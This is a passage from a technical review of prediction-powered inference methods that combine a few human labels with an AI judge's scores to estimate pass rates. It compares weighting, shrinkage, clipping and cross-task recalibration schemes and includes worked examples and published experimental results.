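| Correlation ρ | R for PPI++ (c = 1) | R with the weight halved | Best c | R at the best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

At the best c, the judge never makes the estimate worse than the plain human average. But the improvement over PPI++ is small, and the best c depends on the correlation, which the evaluator doesn't know.

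Shrinkage helps more with pass/fail labels because their weights are noisier. In the running example with 20 labels, halving each weight lowers R from 1.01 to 0.88 for two-fold cross-fitting and from 0.89 to 0.85 for leave-one-out. When the human and the judge each pass 95% of outputs, with the same correlation of 0.5, halving the weights lowers the two-fold R from 2.12 to 1.15. With 100 labels in the running example, it raises the two-fold R from 0.80 to 0.82, so the amount of shrinkage should fall as n grows.

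Ridge estimates stay unbiased under cross-fitting if the evaluator also chooses α without using the fold to which the weight will be applied. With 20 labels and two folds, the evaluator has ten labels for choosing α and estimating the weight. The exact error is known for a fixed c, but not for a cross-validated α.

If the same labels are used to choose the weight and compute the average, multiplying the weight by a fixed c also multiplies the bias by c. The standard error remains too low. The shrunken weight lies between zero and the weight that minimises the plug-in variance, so the plug-in variance still never exceeds the classical variance.

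### Fitting a curve instead of a slope

Eyre and Madras also propose replacing λF with an S-shaped function of the judge score,

g(F) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aF + b)),

which always lies between 0 and 1, like the probability of a pass. They fit a and b to the labelled outputs with a ridge penalty, again chosen by cross-validation, and then apply plain PPI with g(F) as the judge score.

The curve can help when the judge gives graded scores and the human pass rate rises steeply over a narrow range of them. A pass/fail judge gives only two scores, so the curve affects the estimate only through the difference between g(1) and g(0), which is a weight. Without the penalty, this weight equals the ordinary regression slope.

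This version, called Sigmoid-PPI, lacks the factor 1 + n/N, which reduces the weight when unlabelled outputs are few. In the paper's tests, it got worse as the number of labels approached the number of unlabelled outputs, and on some data its error relative to the human average kept growing. Dividing g by 1 + n/N fixed this. Cross-fitting the curve makes the estimate unbiased, for the same reason as with any judge trained on other labels. No exact formula exists for the estimate's error with few labels.

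### Tests on refusal rates

Eyre and Madras tested both methods by estimating how often language models refuse to answer. Their dataset contains more than 50,000 prompts and answers from several models, with human annotations marking which answers are refusals. For each number of labels, they drew 350 random samples, each with 1,000 unlabelled answers, and compared the estimates with the refusal rate in the whole dataset. They measured the mean absolute error, which penalises large errors less than the mean-squared error does.

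With all models pooled, every version of PPI beat the human average, and the ridge and sigmoid versions beat PPI++ when labels were few. At the smallest sample sizes, their error was more than a quarter lower than that of the human average.

Results for individual models varied much more. For one model's answers, PPI++ and the new methods reduced the error by roughly 30%. For another model's answers, PPI++ had up to 20% more error than the human average, while ridge and sigmoid had about 10% less. If the errors have similarly shaped distributions, 20% more absolute error means about 44% more mean-squared error. That is close to the 42% loss calculated earlier for the same-sample estimator with 20 labels and a pass rate of 95%, so a rare outcome could explain an increase this large.

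On the scientific datasets from the original PPI paper, ridge and sigmoid matched or beat both the human average and PPI++. On those covering plankton, proteins and forest cover, PPI++ failed to beat the human average at several sample sizes. The relative gains were largest at around 20 labels, and the ridge results converged to those of PPI++ as the number of labels increased.

These comparisons used PPI++ with an unclipped weight, so they don't show how much ridge adds when the evaluator's software already clips the weight. The experiments measured the error of the estimates but not the coverage of confidence intervals.

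### Judges that give nearly the same score to everything

The two models with opposite results had similar best weights, but the judge's scores varied twice as much for the model where PPI++ succeeded. Eyre and Madras suspect that low variance causes the failures. The weight has Var(F) in its denominator, so a small Var(F) magnifies any error in the covariance. Across their scientific datasets, ridge also tended to improve on PPI++ by more when the judge's variance was small (correlation −0.69), though they had too few datasets for a statistically significant result.

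The weight adjusts to the scale of the scores, so low variance alone cannot be the cause. For a pass/fail judge, however, low variance means nearly all scores are equal, so the weight depends on the few outputs with the other score, as in the earlier calculations for high pass rates. Their refusal data fit this explanation if the judge's scores were pass/fail, as in the paper's formal setup.

Their formula for the variance of PPI++ exaggerates the problem. It assumes that the weight comes from separate labels, and the July 2025 version of the paper includes the term

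2 × (mean of F)² × Var(λ̂).

This term should cancel. The correction is λ̂ times the judge's average on the unlabelled outputs, minus λ̂ times its average on the labelled ones. Both products contain the same λ̂, so they are correlated even though the two averages are independent. The derivation omits their covariance, which contributes the same term with a minus sign. Adding 100 points to every judge score doesn't change the estimate, which confirms that its variance cannot depend on the mean score.

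In the running example with 20 labels, the extra term would be more than 15 times the variance of the human average. The paper's formula for the best α includes this term, so it gives about 10 here, which would cut the weight to under 2% of its value. Without the term, the best α is about 0.06, which keeps 72% of the weight. The experiments are unaffected because they used cross-validation to set α.

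### Clipping the weight

Clipping replaces any weight below 0 with 0 and any weight above 1 with 1. For pass/fail labels and a pass/fail judge that is positively correlated with them, the best weight lies between 0 and 1, so clipping can only move an estimated weight closer to it. In the earlier example of a system with a 95% pass rate, a weight of 2.8 produced an estimated pass rate of 113%. Clipping the weight to 1 brings the estimate to 95%.

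With a useless judge and Gaussian data, about half of the estimated weights are negative, and clipping sets them to zero. This halves the penalty for using the judge, from about 5% to under 3% with 20 labels.

Clipping the weight to between 0 and 1 works poorly for some good judges, because their best weight lies outside that range. If people rate outputs from 1 to 5 and the judge gives a score between 0 and 1, the best weight may be 3 or 4, and clipping it to 1 wastes much of the information in the judge's scores. A judge that scores harmfulness when people score quality needs a negative weight, which clipping changes to 0, so the judge's scores are ignored. Rescaling or reversing the scores before looking at the labels avoids both problems.

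The cross-fitted estimator remains unbiased when the weight is clipped. There is no simple formula for the error with a clipped weight, but for pass/fail data an evaluator can compute it exactly by listing all possible samples, as in the earlier calculation for the same-sample estimator.

### Letting the labels choose the target

Ridge always pulls the weight toward 0. When Arawjo tried fixed targets in simulations for the evalstats software, a target of 0 wasted the information from strong judges and failed badly when the labelling was not random. A target of 1 made weak judges worse than no judge. The software therefore uses a target estimated from the labels:

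1. Compute the PPI++ weight λ̂ and clip it to between 0 and 1.
2. Draw 800 new samples from the labelled outputs, with replacement, and recompute the clipped weight on each.
3. Set the target τ to the share of these samples in which the weight is at least 0.5.
4. Use the weight λ = wλ̂ + (1 − w)τ, where w = n/(n + 20).

With 20 labels, the final weight is halfway between the estimate and the target. With 100, the estimate counts for five sixths. For the earlier sample, in which people passed 17 of 20 outputs and the judge passed 18, the rule gives:

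| Outputs passed by both | PPI++ weight | Target τ | Weight used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.850 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.831 |
| 17 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.793 |

The weights still range from 0 to 0.57, about as widely as with clipping alone. The target comes from the same labels as the weight, so the two tend to be low or high together. In these samples, the rule does little to stabilise the estimate.

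A second change accounts for uncertainty in the weight when computing the interval. Arawjo adds r² × Var(λ̂) to the estimated variance, where r is the difference between the judge's labelled and unlabelled averages and Var(λ̂) is the variance of the weight, estimated from the 800 samples. In the last row of the table, this widens the interval by about 13%. The added term is largest when the labelled sample is unusual, which is when an error in the weight matters most.

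For confidence intervals on numeric scores, evalstats also guards against non-random labelling. If the judge's average on the labelled outputs is unusually far from its average on the rest, it moves the weight toward 1, going halfway when the difference is two standard errors. Random labelling produces a difference at least this large about 5% of the time, and in those samples the guard can overcorrect if the best weight is well below 1.

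The estimate can be biased because the same labels set the weight and enter the average. An evaluator could combine the rule with cross-fitting, but would then have to estimate each weight from fewer labels. No exact error formula exists, so the evidence, including the modest label savings reported earlier, comes from simulations. Arawjo also compared the rule with the cross-fitting of Mani and colleagues. Under random labelling, cross-fitting kept false positives slightly closer to the target rate but gave wider intervals, and it had no more power at the same false-positive rate. When the labelling was not random, cross-fitting's false positives rose sharply.

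### Shrinking the estimates of many tasks

Teams often estimate many averages at once, such as a pass rate for each of 50 topics. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, use all the tasks together to decide how far to trust the judge's own average. Their method, PAS, first computes a PPI++ estimate for each task. It then moves that estimate toward the judge's average on the task's unlabelled outputs:

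PAS estimate = ωⱼ × (PPI++ estimate) + (1 − ωⱼ) × (judge's average), with ωⱼ = ω/(ω + variance of the PPI++ estimate).

PAS shrinks noisier estimates more. A single number, ω, controls the shrinkage for all tasks, and PAS chooses it to minimise an estimate of the average squared error across them. In the February 2025 version of the paper, only the estimates shrink and each task keeps its own weight, although Arawjo describes the method as shrinking the weights.

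PAS is biased because it moves each estimate toward the judge's average, which is usually biased. Suppose that many tasks resemble the running example, with 20 labels each and a known best weight, and that the judge's average is typically off by 10 points. The large-sample bound for PAS then gives an average R of at most 0.47, compared with 0.75 for PPI with the best weight. But each estimate moves 37.5% of the way toward the judge's average, so a task where that average is off by 25 points has a bias of about 9 points and an R of about 1.4.

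In experiments on real data, Li and Ignatiadis estimated the average star rating of 200 products from the text of their reviews, and the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups. They labelled 20% of the items in each task and averaged over 200 random splits. The table gives mean-squared errors, multiplied by 1,000:

| Data and predictor | Classical | Predictions only | PPI++ | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
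| Reviews, general language model | 24.3 | 41.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Reviews, model fine-tuned on other products | 24.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Galaxies | 2.07 | 7.20 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

PAS had the lowest average error in every row, with the largest gain over PPI++ where the predictions alone were already good. However, it did not help on every task. On the galaxy data, PAS beat the classical estimate in 67.3% of groups, compared with 67.7% for PPI++.

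The theory guarantees that, as the number of tasks grows, PAS does at least as well on average as PPI++ or the judge alone. This guarantee assumes that each task's variances and correlation are known, so it leaves out the noise in the weight, although the experiments on real data estimate these quantities. A team could use cross-fitted estimates in the first step, but the second step would still bias them. PAS also provides no confidence intervals, so it is better suited to a team that wants many good estimates than to a team that must defend a single result.

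### Recalibrating the judge with other tasks' labels

Another way to use related tasks is to improve the judge's scores before applying PPI. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) proposes a method called GREPPI. For each target task, it pools the labels from all the other tasks and fits a curve that converts judge scores into expected human labels. It fits the curve by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. GREPPI then applies PPI to the target task with the converted scores, using that task's own labels for the correction.

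The curve must be nonlinear to help in large samples. A linear conversion replaces F with aF + b, which for any non-zero a leaves ρ² unchanged, and so doesn't change the variance at the best weight. PPI++ approaches this variance as the number of labels grows, and Emmenegger and colleagues conclude that linear recalibration cannot beat PPI++ asymptotically. At best, a curve replaces ρ² with the share of the variance of Y that is explained by the average human label at each judge score.

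Recalibration can help a lot with graded scores. Suppose a judge uses the scores 1 to 5 equally often, and people pass 90% of the outputs with a score of 5 but only 10% of the rest. The squared correlation between the scores and the human labels is 0.27. Recalibrating with the right curve raises it to 0.53, which lowers the best possible R from 0.73 to 0.47. For a pass/fail judge, every conversion is linear, so recalibration cannot raise the squared correlation.

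If the tasks differ too much, a shared curve fits none of them well. A second method, AREPPI, mixes the shared curve with one fitted to the target task. It splits the target's labels into two halves, builds a mixture on each half, and applies it to the other. In simulations with very different tasks, AREPPI had lower error than GREPPI once it had enough labels. When the tasks were similar, GREPPI did better with few labels.

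With λ fixed at 1, GREPPI is unbiased if the team draws each task's labelled outputs independently of the others. The converted scores can then be treated as a fixed judge's scores, so the variance formula for plain PPI is exact for any n. AREPPI with λ = 1 is also unbiased, for the same reason as cross-prediction, but its exact error is unknown. Estimating λ on the target's labels brings back the bias and the understated standard error. Cross-fitting λ avoids the bias in GREPPI, but AREPPI would need the nested splits described earlier for trained predictors.

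Emmenegger and colleagues applied the methods to an audit of election information. They asked whether three language models gave different answers before the 2024 US presidential election when the user mentioned a race or a party. Each of the 72 tasks compared one model's answers under two versions of the prompt, across 186 questions. For 40 questions per task, about five people rated how similar the two answers were in meaning, giving about 14,400 ratings in total. GPT-5 mini was the judge.

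Because most pairs had no human rating, the audit could not measure error or coverage. It compared only interval widths, with λ = 1 because estimated weights make intervals too narrow at this sample size. GREPPI gave the narrowest intervals, and AREPPI's widths came closer to GREPPI's as the number of labels increased. The comparison was with plain PPI, so part of the gain may come from rescaling the scores, which PPI++ can also do.

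In a second experiment, the scores of GPT-5 mini served as the truth and the older GPT-4o mini was the judge, so every true average was known. The relationship between the two sets of scores was visibly curved, and GREPPI had a lower mean-squared error than PPI++ over 100 random draws of the labels. Estimating λ reduced coverage for every method that estimated it, while fixing it at 1 improved coverage and barely changed GREPPI's error. These results support GREPPI when the relationship is curved, but they come from two language models, which may make more similar mistakes than a model and a person.

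### Borrowing the weight itself

The result on linear recalibration compares methods that are given the best weight, so borrowing a linear weight from other tasks could still help when labels are few. A team can estimate λ on those tasks and use it unchanged on the new one. Emmenegger and colleagues note that survey statisticians already have an estimator of this kind, which takes its regression slope from other parts of the population.

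A weight estimated from other tasks keeps the new task's estimate unbiased if labels are drawn independently across tasks, and the formula for a fixed weight gives the estimate's exact variance. If ten other tasks match the running example and have 20 labels each, pooling their covariances gives R = 0.76 for a new task with 20 labels, compared with 0.89 for leave-one-out on the new task's own labels.

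The tasks do not have to match closely. In the running example with 20 labels, borrowing has a lower error than leave-one-out if the borrowed weight is typically within about 0.37 of the best one. With 100 labels, it must be within about 0.16, because the task's own labels then give a much better estimate of the weight.
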